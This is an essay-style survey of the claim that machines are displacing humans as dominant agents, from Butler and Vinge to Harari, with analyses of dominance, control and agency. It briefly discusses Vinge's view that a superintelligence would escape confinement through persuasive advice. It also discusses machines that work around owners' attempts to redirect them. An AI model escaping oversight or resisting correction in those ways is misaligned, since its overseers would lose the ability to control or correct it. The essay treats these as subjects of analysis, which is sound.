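# The Claim That Machines Are Replacing Humans as the Dominant Agents of Civilisation

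## The claim that the human era is ending, and its history

Humans have run every farm, court, army and market in recorded history. Some writers hold that machines are replacing them, or will replace them, as the dominant agents of civilisation. This claim, referred to here as the transition claim, is older than the electronic computer. Novelists, mathematicians, historians and philosophers have all made it, sometimes in nearly the same words, but they have meant different things by it.

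The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a much-quoted version of the claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so he gave a range of dates. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He gave no year for the end of the human era itself, saying only that it would follow perhaps a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two.

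He saw four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity; people might become so closely linked to their computers that the two together could be considered superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. In the last two cases the successors are altered people, so it is not obvious that machines have replaced humans.

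Vinge argued that the human era would end because people would lose control of their machines. A machine far more intelligent than people would no more be their tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of keeping control and rejected both. He thought confinement would fail because a mind a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with helpful advice that incidentally set it free. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. The argument about rules is stronger because it requires only rivalry between firms or armies, while the argument about confinement assumes a machine already far ahead of its keepers. Vinge also described a future in which he would be wrong, where hardware progress levelled off in the early 2000s because engineers could not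 automate the design of ever more complex machines, and no machine ever woke up.

Thirty years later, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar claim on different grounds. His 2023 essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, focuses on language rather than the old fear of machines that kill or enslave people. Harari argues that people created laws, money, gods and human rights by telling stories. The printing press and radio could spread such stories, but of these technologies only AI can make up new ones. This argument draws on his account of how humans came to rule, in which shared stories let thousands of strangers cooperate. In the extracts that Bownds (2023) reproduced in *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history*, Harari describes the possible result as "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated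 part." He qualifies this with "potentially" in the preceding sentence. According to The Japan News' *Yuval Noah Harari Sees AI’s Rise Marking Historical Crossroads* (2025), he considers the arrival of a machine that can make such stories the greatest crossroads since life began four billion years ago.

By January 2026 Harari had dropped the "potentially". He told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", and he named law, books and religion, according to the transcript that Digital Watch published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He put each prediction as a conditional, such as that if laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. A court's judgment and an essay about the case both consist of words, but bailiffs and banks act on the judgment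 because it has an authority that skill at writing does not confer.

Harari's partial answer is legal personhood. Many countries already let companies hold property and sue, and New Zealand has recognised rivers as legal persons, but human executives or trustees make the decisions. He argued that an AI could soon make them itself, and that a state that granted AIs this status would be adding legal authority to their skill. The outcome therefore depends on legislators as much as on engineers.

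The most cautious wording comes from three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote of "the transition to a machine intelligence era" in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, and the phrase remains in the summary of a later version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018). In the later version, they state outright that they are not arguing that such a development is plausible or probable. They assume it and ask what good policy would then look like, so it is a mistake to cite them as forecasting the end of human dominance. They also do not clearly describe an era in which machines rule. They imagine machines that could do almost all human work, including research, and policy that would aim to give everyone alive at the time a share of the benefit.

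### The idea before the computer

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, found the idea in print within four years of Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had already marvelled at machines making machines in a novel of 1844. Darwin added an explanation of how things that reproduce with small variations can improve without anyone planning it.

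On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed Cellarius. Butler observed that machines had developed far faster than any animal or plant and were gaining the power to regulate themselves. He wrote that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors" and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought this need not be unpleasant. The machines would still depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring, so they would probably treat people kindly, at least until they could reproduce without help.

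He had seen machines as humanity's successors, but he changed his mind twice over the next nine years, though steam-driven industry stayed much the same. In a letter of 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body that add to people's powers. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) they are closer to parasites: people put endless labour and money into making machines breed better, because it pays, and the machines flourish while human bodies decline from lack of hard use. *Erewhon* also contains a reply to the objection that no machine gives birth to another. Some plants cannot reproduce without bees, and in an ant colony only some members breed, yet nobody denies that plants and ants reproduce. Machines might likewise reproduce as a society, through other machines and through people.

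Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, sketched a learning machine of wheels and bands, in which a band tightened whenever the two wheels it joined turned together. He noted that if such machines built others with slight differences, natural selection would fully apply to them. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in the care of a global Machine that never conquered them, and they die when its repair apparatus breaks down. The plot of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", centres on a fight for the document that robots need to make more robots. S. Fowler Wright in 1929 and John W. Campbell in 1932 came close to Vinge's idea by imagining machines that speed up their own development by designing their offspring. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, also in 1929, expected people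 to merge gradually with machinery, though he allowed that humanity might split in two, with one branch returning to a simpler life.

The most prominent theme in Taylor and Dorin's survey is the displacement of humans by intelligent machines. Most of the writers they surveyed thought the evolution of such machines was inevitable, and only Čapek gave much thought to humans controlling how the machines reproduce. The survey covers mainly English-language writing, mostly by young white men, and Taylor and Dorin suspect a bias towards gloom.

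A sceptic can cite the claim's long history as a reason to doubt it, since people have seen their successors in steam engines, then in factories, then in computers, and Butler's large self-reproducing machines have still not appeared. But Butler gave no date, so the time that has passed since 1863 does not prove him wrong. The British statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, did give one. In the 1960s he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" by the end of the twentieth century, and no one did.

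### Agents, superintelligence and transformative AI

Present-day versions of the claim use terms that Butler did not have, such as "AI agent". An AI agent is a program that is given a goal and chooses and takes its own steps, using the result of each to choose the next, without a person approving each one. A model with access to a brokerage account and instructions to invest would be an agent in this sense, but the same model would barely be one as a chatbot answering a single question.

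Harari uses the word "agent" more broadly. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he contrasted AI with the printing press and the atom bomb, whose owners decided what to print and which cities to bomb. At Davos, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he compared AI to a knife that chooses for itself whether to make a salad or kill someone. The comparison conveys independence but leaves open whose goal the knife serves. If it serves its owner's goal, a human may still be the agent that matters.

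Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom and colleagues add the economic condition that it could bring about revolutionary advances across many sectors in much less time than such advances now take. Agency and superintelligence need not occur together. A program that rejects loan applications may act without supervision but be good at nothing else, and some versions of the transition claim require only a large number of such programs.

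The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects, whatever its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Their own definition starts from what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it had. They give the example of electricity, because trying to eliminate it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. They then grade such change by how broad and how extreme it is.

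| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical parallel | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools; swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Software that automates decisions from start to finish; computers that people operate in ordinary language |
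| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, but extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can together do most economically relevant tasks |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that AI could reach even the top level of their scale without matching human intelligence in every area. More important for the transition claim, the scale does not measure who is in charge. The industrial revolution is at the top level, and humans ran civilisation both before and after it. AI could change society as much and still leave humans in charge. Conversely, a change confined to warfare or policing would rank low on the scale but could take a great deal of power over people's lives out of human hands.

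### Begun, coming, or welcome

Much of the confusion around the subject comes from conflating the claims that the change has begun, that it will come, and that people ought to welcome or resist it. Measurements of the present can help show whether the change has begun, but whether it will come is a matter for forecasting, and no measurement settles what people ought to want.

Harari's 2026 statements shift between predicting that AIs will take control and saying that they are already doing so. In an interview with The Economist, he observed that human finance governs the lives of cows and chickens, which have no idea that finance exists. "This is likely to be our position in ten years," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*. In the same interview, he said that AIs will take control within ten years but immediately added that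 this is not inevitable, according to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian account of the conversation. In an interview with Veda 24, quoted in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he used the present tense: "The AIs are taking over the financial system." He also repeated the cow comparison in that interview, this time saying we would be in that position in ten or twenty years.

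The present-tense version of the claim is the boldest and has the least support. Harari's reason is that AI is well suited to bureaucracy, because an AI system can retain enormous numbers of transactions and no bank clerk can remember every one. That is a good reason to expect banks to delegate decisions to AI, but it does not show how many they have delegated so far.

Harari's forecasts raise a different problem because he means them as warnings. He wants governments to prevent what he predicts, so his prediction implicitly depends on their failing to act. Vinge's prediction had no such condition. He argued that even if every government feared the outcome, the advantages of automation are so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. If governments did step in and kept humans in control, that would prove Vinge wrong but not Harari.

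People who agree about the future have disagreed from the start about whether to welcome or resist it. In Campbell's 1932 story, the last two humans console themselves that the machines, as children of men, will carry evolution on. Bernal called normal man an evolutionary dead end, without lamenting it. In *Erewhon*, Butler feared the degeneration of the human race. Liking or disliking the prospect is not evidence about whether it will happen.

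### Four blanks to fill

Without any judgment about whether the change is good or bad, the claim is a factual one that needs four details: who the new agents are, in what sense they dominate, when the human era ends, and what causes the change. Many statements of the claim omit at least one.

The agents might be a single superintelligence, the "millions and billions" of separate AIs that Harari expects in banks, companies, universities and armies, or people so altered that their ancestors would not recognise them. Dominance is harder to define. It could mean the larger share of output, decisions or cultural invention, or the power to overrule everyone else, and an agent could have one of these without the others. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which intelligence hardly matters. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, they could outnumber human voters and outvote them.

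Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the Davos session, raised another sense of the word when she said that people still value human athletes although animals and machines outperform them. Harari answered that thinking is different, because people define themselves by it. Both were talking about human self-regard, which people could lose without losing power, and vice versa.

A time limit matters because without one the claim can never be proved wrong. It also matters what causes the change, because that determines what would stop it. A ban on self-improving software would do little if the change comes from banks and ministries trusting ordinary programs a bit more each year.

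Four framings recur in the literature, and they differ on what the new agents are, what counts as dominance, when the human era ends, and why. In Butler's evolutionary framing, the new agents are machines that reproduce and vary. Selection, by nature or by the market, drives the change, and the human era ends when the machines can multiply without human help. In Vinge's acceleration framing, self-accelerating technical progress produces superhuman intelligences that people cannot control, and the human era ends shortly after the first one appears. The main example of the geological framing is the "Novacene" of the British scientist James Lovelock, in which human technology gives rise to a new, nonorganic form of life. Dominance here means influence over the whole planet, and the change marks a new division of Earth's history. The gradual-transfer framing comes closest to Harari's remarks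 about finance. In this framing, people and institutions hand over one decision after another to whatever decides faster or better, until a large number of AI systems make most of the decisions that shape people's lives. No single date marks the change.

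## What it would mean for machines to dominate and to be agents

The transition claim depends on the words "dominant" and "agent", but its proponents rarely define either. Dominance can mean at least five things: physical impact on the planet, share of economic output, share of the decisions that matter, control over what happens, or explanatory weight, meaning how much a historian must cite someone's choices to explain events. Since an agent can lead in one sense and not in another, two people could agree on every fact about machines and still disagree about whether the human era is ending.

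### Five senses of dominance

Physical impact is the easiest form of dominance to measure. In *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems* (1997), Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues argued that humans dominate the planet. They cited estimates that people had transformed or degraded 39 to 50 per cent of the land surface. Humanity was using more than half of the accessible fresh runoff, and over the previous two thousand years it had driven as many as a quarter of all bird species to extinction.

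Their figures for nitrogen are the most useful for comparing one kind of agent with another. Most organisms can use nitrogen only after it has been "fixed", or combined with another element. Before people intervened on a large scale, bacteria and similar microbes, the only organisms that can fix nitrogen, fixed 90 to 130 million tonnes a year on land. By 1990 fertiliser factories were fixing 80 million tonnes a year, crops such as soybeans added about 40 million, and the burning of fossil fuels added more than 20 million, so the human contribution at least equalled that of the microbes. But the 40 million tonnes from crops was also the work of bacteria, which live in the plants' roots. It counts as human because farmers chose to plant the crops, so even a physical measure can depend on a judgment about who was in charge.

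At the end of the paper, Vitousek and colleagues move from impact to control. "It is clear that we control much of Earth," they write, shortly after observing that people are changing the planet faster than they are coming to understand it. One of their own examples shows why those two statements are hard to reconcile. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators because the chemicals were not toxic, and scientists later discovered that they destroy the ozone layer. People had been altering the upper atmosphere for years without knowing or intending it. They gained some control only after they had measured the damage and governments had agreed to act on it.

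Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared the dry weight of all living things with the weight of every solid object that people have made and still use. In 1900 the objects weighed 3 per cent as much as life. Their mass then doubled about every twenty years, and the two totals crossed at about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, give or take six years. Counting the water in living things moves the crossing to about 2037. Most of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel, so the result does not show that machines outweigh life. The world's 1.3 billion cars weigh about two billion tonnes, roughly 0.2 per cent of the human-made total.

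Cars rank much higher by movement than by mass. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025) multiplies the mass of each group by the distance it travels in a year. By this measure, the world's passenger vehicles move roughly as much as all life on Earth and about ten times as much as human bodies. Bacteria and similar microbes weigh about a hundred times as much as cars, but cars move at least 800 times as much. Neither ranking measures who decides where the cars go.

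A share of economic output can mean a share of the work or a share of the proceeds. Machines own nothing, so the proceeds of their work go to their owners. If machines did nearly all the work and human shareholders took nearly all the income, machines would dominate the economy by the first measure and humans by the second. If a state granted AIs the legal personhood that Harari discusses, machines could begin to receive proceeds too.

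Counting decisions is harder, because a trading program can make more of them in a morning than a finance minister makes in a career. A sensible count would weight each decision by how much difference another choice would have made, and to how many people. It would also have to separate strategic decisions from the tactical and operational ones that carry them out, a distinction drawn in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). For a retailer, closing all its shops to sell online is a strategic decision, while changing the range of products is a lower-level one. People can usually tell quite soon whether an operational decision was wrong, but a strategic mistake may stay hidden for years. A company that let software make every operational decision might therefore give up less control, and take less risk, than one that let software choose its strategy.

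Something has explanatory weight only if its choices help explain what happened, so being a cause is not enough. Historians need the plague bacterium to explain fourteenth-century Europe, but they do not refer to its choices. Software is harder to classify. In the Flash Crash of 2010, as Chin and colleagues recount, ordinary trading algorithms entered a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. Explaining the crash requires describing how the programs responded to one another, as well as mentioning the people who wrote them and the exchanges that admitted them, though none of these people chose a crash.

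### Control

In everyday speech, control is a relation between two parties. A guard, for example, controls a prisoner if he can stop or redirect him. Chin and colleagues think this leaves out what people want control for, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. In their definition, someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals achieved by luck.

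They give four conditions, which they illustrate with an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C:

- The person must be able to set the goal, and to change it when circumstances change.
- The heating system must run a continuous loop, in which it senses the temperature, decides what to do and acts.
- The system must have enough capacity for whatever the environment does to it, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a thermostat that takes one reading a year, or a powerful heater that someone has configured never to run at full power.
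- Where the parts of a system have goals, those goals must fit together well enough. This hardly matters for a thermostat but matters a great deal for a delivery company, whose drivers have plans of their own.

If a driver steals a delivery company's truck and its load, the driver controls them and the company does not. Control is therefore always relative to a particular agent and a particular level. A company that loses one truck can send another and still deliver the parcels, so it loses control at the lower level, of the truck, but keeps it at the higher level, of deliveries.

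Humans can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, which matters a great deal for the transition claim. Two booksellers on Amazon once used repricing programs that reacted to each other until a book cost more than 23 million dollars. No one could sell it at that price, and neither program gained anything. Courts that have to check large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence may lose the ability to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI has acquired judicial power. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. With so few suppliers, a single failure could make many firms lose control at the same time.

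The claim that machines are replacing humans as the dominant agents requires evidence that humans are losing that position and separate evidence that machines are taking it. People often treat evidence of the first as if it established both. But humans could lose their dominance without machines gaining it, for example in a civilisation where neither humans nor machines could reliably achieve anything.

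The definition also has a gap. If a machine ran the world and gave people whatever they asked for within generous limits, they could set and achieve goals. They would count as being in control at every level they cared about, even though the machine could overrule them at any time. Chin and colleagues accept something close to this, since they do not think humans need direct control over AI systems to keep control of what matters to them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a slave with a kindly master is still dominated, because the master could interfere at will even if he never does. Both notions are useful for assessing the transition claim. The ability to set and achieve goals shows what control people have lost, and the power to stop or redirect others shows whether anyone else has gained it.

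### How much agency the claim requires

Accounts of agency range from very permissive to very demanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is near the permissive end. Dennett proposed predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this works reliably and in detail, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, in the only sense Dennett thought worth having. A chess program qualifies, since its opponent does best by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. A thermostat barely qualifies. A lectern does not, because assuming that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what we can already predict from its weight.

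Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set stricter conditions for agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). An agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it responds. Whether something meets these conditions depends on what the observer can see, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. Their example is a machine that learns noughts and crosses. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve and would call it an agent, but someone who can read the underlying program sees a fixed procedure for adjusting its moves and no longer sees it adapt. Similarly, a customer who deals with a company's AI agent today and an engineer who trains it may disagree about whether it is an agent, and on this account neither is mistaken.

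More demanding accounts require an agent to have its own goals. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, models agency on living things, which have to keep themselves in existence and for which things can therefore go well or badly. On such an account, a bacterium swimming towards food can be an agent but a chess program is not one, the reverse of what most people would say. Chin and colleagues instead distinguish entities, which can set goals, from systems, which entities use to reach their goals. Their thermostat is only a system, because a person chose the temperature, but a highly autonomous AI can be both an entity and a system.

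An objector may say that a machine's goals always come from its makers or users, so a human remains the real agent however clever the machine is. Harari's example of a knife that chooses between making a salad and killing someone leaves this objection unanswered. Dennett answered it with a thought experiment. Someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century hibernates until then in a capsule inside a robot built to protect it. Nobody can foresee what the robot will face, so it has to form its own plans, and some of these may serve its survival better than its passenger's. The robot's goals came from the passenger, but human goals also came from something else: natural selection, which built bodies that preserve genes. People still routinely use contraception, which keeps their genes from being passed on. If a goal stops being one's own because something else put it there, humans have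 no goals of their own either.

That reply shows that a borrowed goal can become a machine's own, but not when this happens. One practical test is what the machine does when its owner changes their mind. If it changes course, the owner's goals still govern, and the machine is an instrument with a lot of discretion. If it carries on and works around attempts to redirect it, then for most purposes it has goals of its own, wherever they came from. The test can give a false alarm, because a badly designed program may carry on only because no one gave it a way to stop.

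On the most demanding accounts of agency, an agent must be conscious. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), held that a mental state is a genuine belief or intention only if its possessor could in principle be conscious of that state. On that view, a machine that cannot be conscious doesn't really want anything, and talk of its goals is a figure of speech.

How much agency the transition claim requires depends on the sense of dominance. Impact and output require none, as bacteria and steam engines show. A share of decisions requires something like an agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense, which responds to circumstances in ways that nobody specified case by case. Control requires goals, and explanatory weight requires choices that would have been different if the goals had been. None of the five senses requires consciousness. Chin and colleagues make this point with companies,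 which they describe as wanting profit although no one supposes that companies feel anything. If an unconscious company can outcompete a person for money or territory, so can an unconscious machine.

Someone who accepts Searle's view can still reject the claim's wording and say that machines have displaced the last real agents without becoming agents themselves. That would change how the outcome is described, but not what is predicted to happen. Consciousness would matter more to whether such a future would be good.

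### Five hard cases

A definition of dominance would be of little use if it made bacteria or horses the rulers of the world. The table applies the five senses of dominance to five cases, combining impact and output in one column.

| Case | Impact or output | Decisions | Control | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and humans | Bacteria by mass; humans on many newer measures | Humans | Humans, in part | Humans |
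| Horses in a horse-powered economy | Horses do much of the heavy work; owners take the proceeds | Humans | Humans | Humans |
| An autopilot and its crew | Autopilot flies most of the route | Autopilot by number, crew by weight | Crew, if they can react in time | Crew, airline and manufacturer |
| A child king and his regent | Mostly the king's subjects | Regent | Regent, until the king can act | Regent |
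| A company run by software for human owners | Software does the work; owners take the profit | Software | Owners, while they can still change its goals | Disputed |

Bacteria show why mass is a poor measure of dominance. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) is a census of all the kingdoms of life, and Caltech Magazine's *Earth in the Balance* gives the human share of the total as one nine-thousandth. Bacteria have the second-largest share, after plants. They can also defeat humans at particular goals, such as curing a resistant infection. People have no general power to stop them, so the human lead in control is only partial. But bacteria are not dominant agents of civilisation, because they have no part in its decisions and pursue no goals that extend beyond their immediate surroundings.

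Doing most of the work is not enough to make something dominant in any sense that matters. A nineteenth-century city could not have moved its goods without horses, yet no one would say that horses dominated the period. A horse makes small decisions about its footing and sometimes bolts, but people bred it, chose its route and sold it, and it received only its keep. Engines have likewise done most of the heavy work in rich countries for generations without becoming dominant.

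The autopilot is the first case in which control is in doubt. The crew choose the destination and can disconnect the system, but an off switch is useful only to people who notice in time that something is wrong and know what to do next. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic system called MCAS, acting on false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots had switches that cut the system's power to the tail, and the second crew used them but could not recover the aircraft. All 346 people on the two flights died. Both crews lost control, but nothing else gained it, because the software was not pursuing anything that the crashes achieved. Chin and colleagues cite the self-driving car as a case where AI has taken over the entire loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Its passenger may have even less chance to intervene than a pilot,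 but still chooses where to go.

One party can hold formal authority while another holds control, and the first can later take control too. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, when he was four. His mother, Anne of Austria, governed in his name as regent with her minister, Cardinal Mazarin. Their choices, and hardly at all his, explain French policy in the 1640s. After Mazarin died in 1661, Louis began to govern for himself. People who expect humans to keep legal authority over machines that decide everything are in effect describing a regency. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether the nominal ruler is becoming more or less able to govern. Louis became more able as he grew up, but people who stop making decisions tend to get worse at making them.

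A company run by software for human owners comes closest to what many present-day writers fear. No large company works quite like this, but Klarna's customer-service department has come near it. In 2024 the payments firm reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. The firm cut back on hiring. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the company had gone too far and began to rehire. Software had made most of the department's decisions for a time, but managers could still see the problem, change the goal and reverse course while there were people to hire who knew the work. If every firm had made the same change twenty years earlier, Klarna's managers would have had the same legal power but been much less able to use it.

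### Whether the present is human-dominated

The claim that a human-dominated period is ending assumes that there is one. Vitousek and colleagues make a good case that humans dominate other species, but this does not show that humans collectively direct their own civilisation. Even the physical impact is very uneven. A subsistence farmer in 1990 had very little, and the paper's map of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels shows most of them coming from the developed regions of the northern temperate zone.

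Chin and colleagues have trouble with the same point. They describe humanity as an entity with no central authority or explicit objectives, whose goals emerge from billions of people through culture and markets, yet they also write that it has been largely "in the driver's seat" throughout history. These descriptions are hard to reconcile if control begins with setting goals. They try to resolve this by letting an observer infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as one might infer that the field of mathematics aims to discover mathematical truths. This works for mathematics, where members roughly agree on what counts as success, but applied to humanity it risks treating any long-run trend as a goal achieved. They also discuss social theorists who think no one can command a political system from outside, only disturb it and see what it does. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who observes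 a system and reliably brings about a desired result by shaping the conditions around it has imperfect but meaningful control. That seems right for a central bank, but less obviously so for humanity, which has no comparable body to do the observing and shaping.

The political theorist David Runciman offers a more radical challenge in *The Handover* (2023), where he argues that people began to hand power to artificial agents centuries ago, when they built modern states and corporations. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 compared the state to an automaton and called it an artificial man. States and corporations can make decisions and keep promises for longer than any human lives. A state repays debts taken on by ministers who have since died, and a corporation survives even when all its staff have been replaced. Runciman credits states and corporations with much of modern prosperity,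 but also with a destructive power that no group of individuals could match. He calls their rise the first singularity and thinks AI may bring a second. His main concern is what will happen when states and corporations work with AI, since thinking machines may suit them better as partners than people do.

If Runciman is right, the human era in the strict sense ended some time ago, or at least humans have long shared it with artificial agents. The transition claim would then describe a change from one kind of artificial agent to another.

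In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit consider whether states and corporations are agents. They define an agent as anything that represents its surroundings, has motives, and acts on those motives in light of its representations. A group can meet these conditions, and they argue that its views are not simply the sum of its members' views. They use a puzzle from legal theory in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it.

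| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for liability and rejects liability. To be consistent, the court must overrule the majority on one of the three questions. If it decides by the votes on the two conditions, it will find the defendant liable although two of its three judges think otherwise. The verdict is then the court's, and a survey of the judges' opinions on liability would not have predicted it. Groups that must act consistently over many years face this problem repeatedly. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group has a mind of its own in a modest and unmysterious sense, though they do not think it is conscious.

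The natural reply to Runciman is that states and corporations still run on human decisions. Someone has to sign the order, load the ship and collect the tax. The judges' case weakens this reply a little, since a human cast every vote and the outcome was still not what most of them wanted. But the reply holds as long as institutions depend on people, even if those people disagree with some outcomes. That dependence has had large effects. Officials leak, workers strike, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. In December 1989 much of the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. An artificial agent made up of people who can refuse to cooperate is under a kind of human control, even when no one person is in charge of it.

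Human members also supply judgment that no one has written down. Chin and colleagues observe that organisations never fully specify what they want from their staff, and rely on common sense and shared norms to fill the gap. This makes employees less obedient than software in some respects and more reliable in others. The reply to Runciman therefore holds for states and corporations as they have existed so far, which needed people's cooperation, but it depends on who holds the posts. Each post that passes from a person to a program removes one human who could have refused, so newer artificial agents may not need that cooperation. Whether this is happening, and whether it would lead to disempowerment, are separate questions of evidence.

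### When humans and machines act together

All of this requires telling human contributions from those of machines, which is often impossible. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, as Chin and colleagues relate it, someone had asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the offending slogan later without sending it for approval. The company dismissed its chief executive. The facts support describing the slogan either as a machine's decision that people failed to check or as a human decision made with a careless choice of tool.

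Some philosophers would not separate people from their tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Chin and colleagues borrow a related idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who used the word "actant" for both people and devices. If tools can be parts of people, what a person achieves with AI is a human achievement, and machines could never displace humans merely by becoming more useful to them. Butler's 1865 letter, which describes machines as extensions of the human body, has much the same implication.

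A notebook returns only what its owner put in it, but an AI system can supply the option, the argument for it and the wording of the approval. To judge who makes the decisions when people and machines work together, it makes sense to ask what would change if each were replaced. For example, a loan officer might work with a scoring model. If a different officer would have approved nearly all the same loans, but a different model would have led to very different approvals, the model is making most of the decisions even though the officer signs them. If officers often overrule the model and their corrections turn out to be right, the decisions are substantially human.

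The replacement test measures shares of decisions. It is a weaker measure of control, because an officer who has never overruled the model may still have the authority to do so, and might use it if the model began to reject everyone in the town. To find out, one would have to give the officer some bad recommendations and see which ones the officer approved.

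## What makes a period a new era: the Anthropocene and the Novacene

Anyone who claims that a human era is ending assumes that history has eras and that people can recognise the end of one. Historians have long disputed how to divide the past. The best-documented attempt to test a claim of this kind was made by geologists, who spent fifteen years considering whether human activity had started a new epoch in Earth's history and reached a decision in 2024.

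### How historians divide time

A historical period is a stretch of time in which one set of arrangements shapes most of what happens in the subject under study. A boundary marks the point where another set replaces it. Much can change within a period, so a lot of change does not by itself make a boundary. A war or revolution can help to date one, but some big events leave the underlying arrangements largely unchanged.

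The boundaries between eras also differ by subject. The First World War changed warfare, the politics of the Middle East and Europe's position in the world. It is a poor dividing line in women's history, because much of the factory work women took on was temporary and they gained the vote in only a few countries.

Period boundaries also differ by region. In *Rethinking the Long 19th Century in World History*, Stearns tests a period that many textbooks use, from about 1750 to the First World War. He asks how many regions it fits, how sharply it contrasts with what came before, and whether its supposed new themes of imperialism, revolution and industry run through all of it. It fits western Europe and India well enough, but not Russia or Japan, where the decisive reforms came later in the nineteenth century. Steamships became a decisive force in world affairs only from the 1840s, and the main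 European scramble for Africa came after 1860. Meanwhile, trade patterns and food crops that had spread since the fifteenth century kept reshaping societies well after 1750. Stearns accepts that much changed in these years, but thinks that most of the worldwide change does not line up with the dates.

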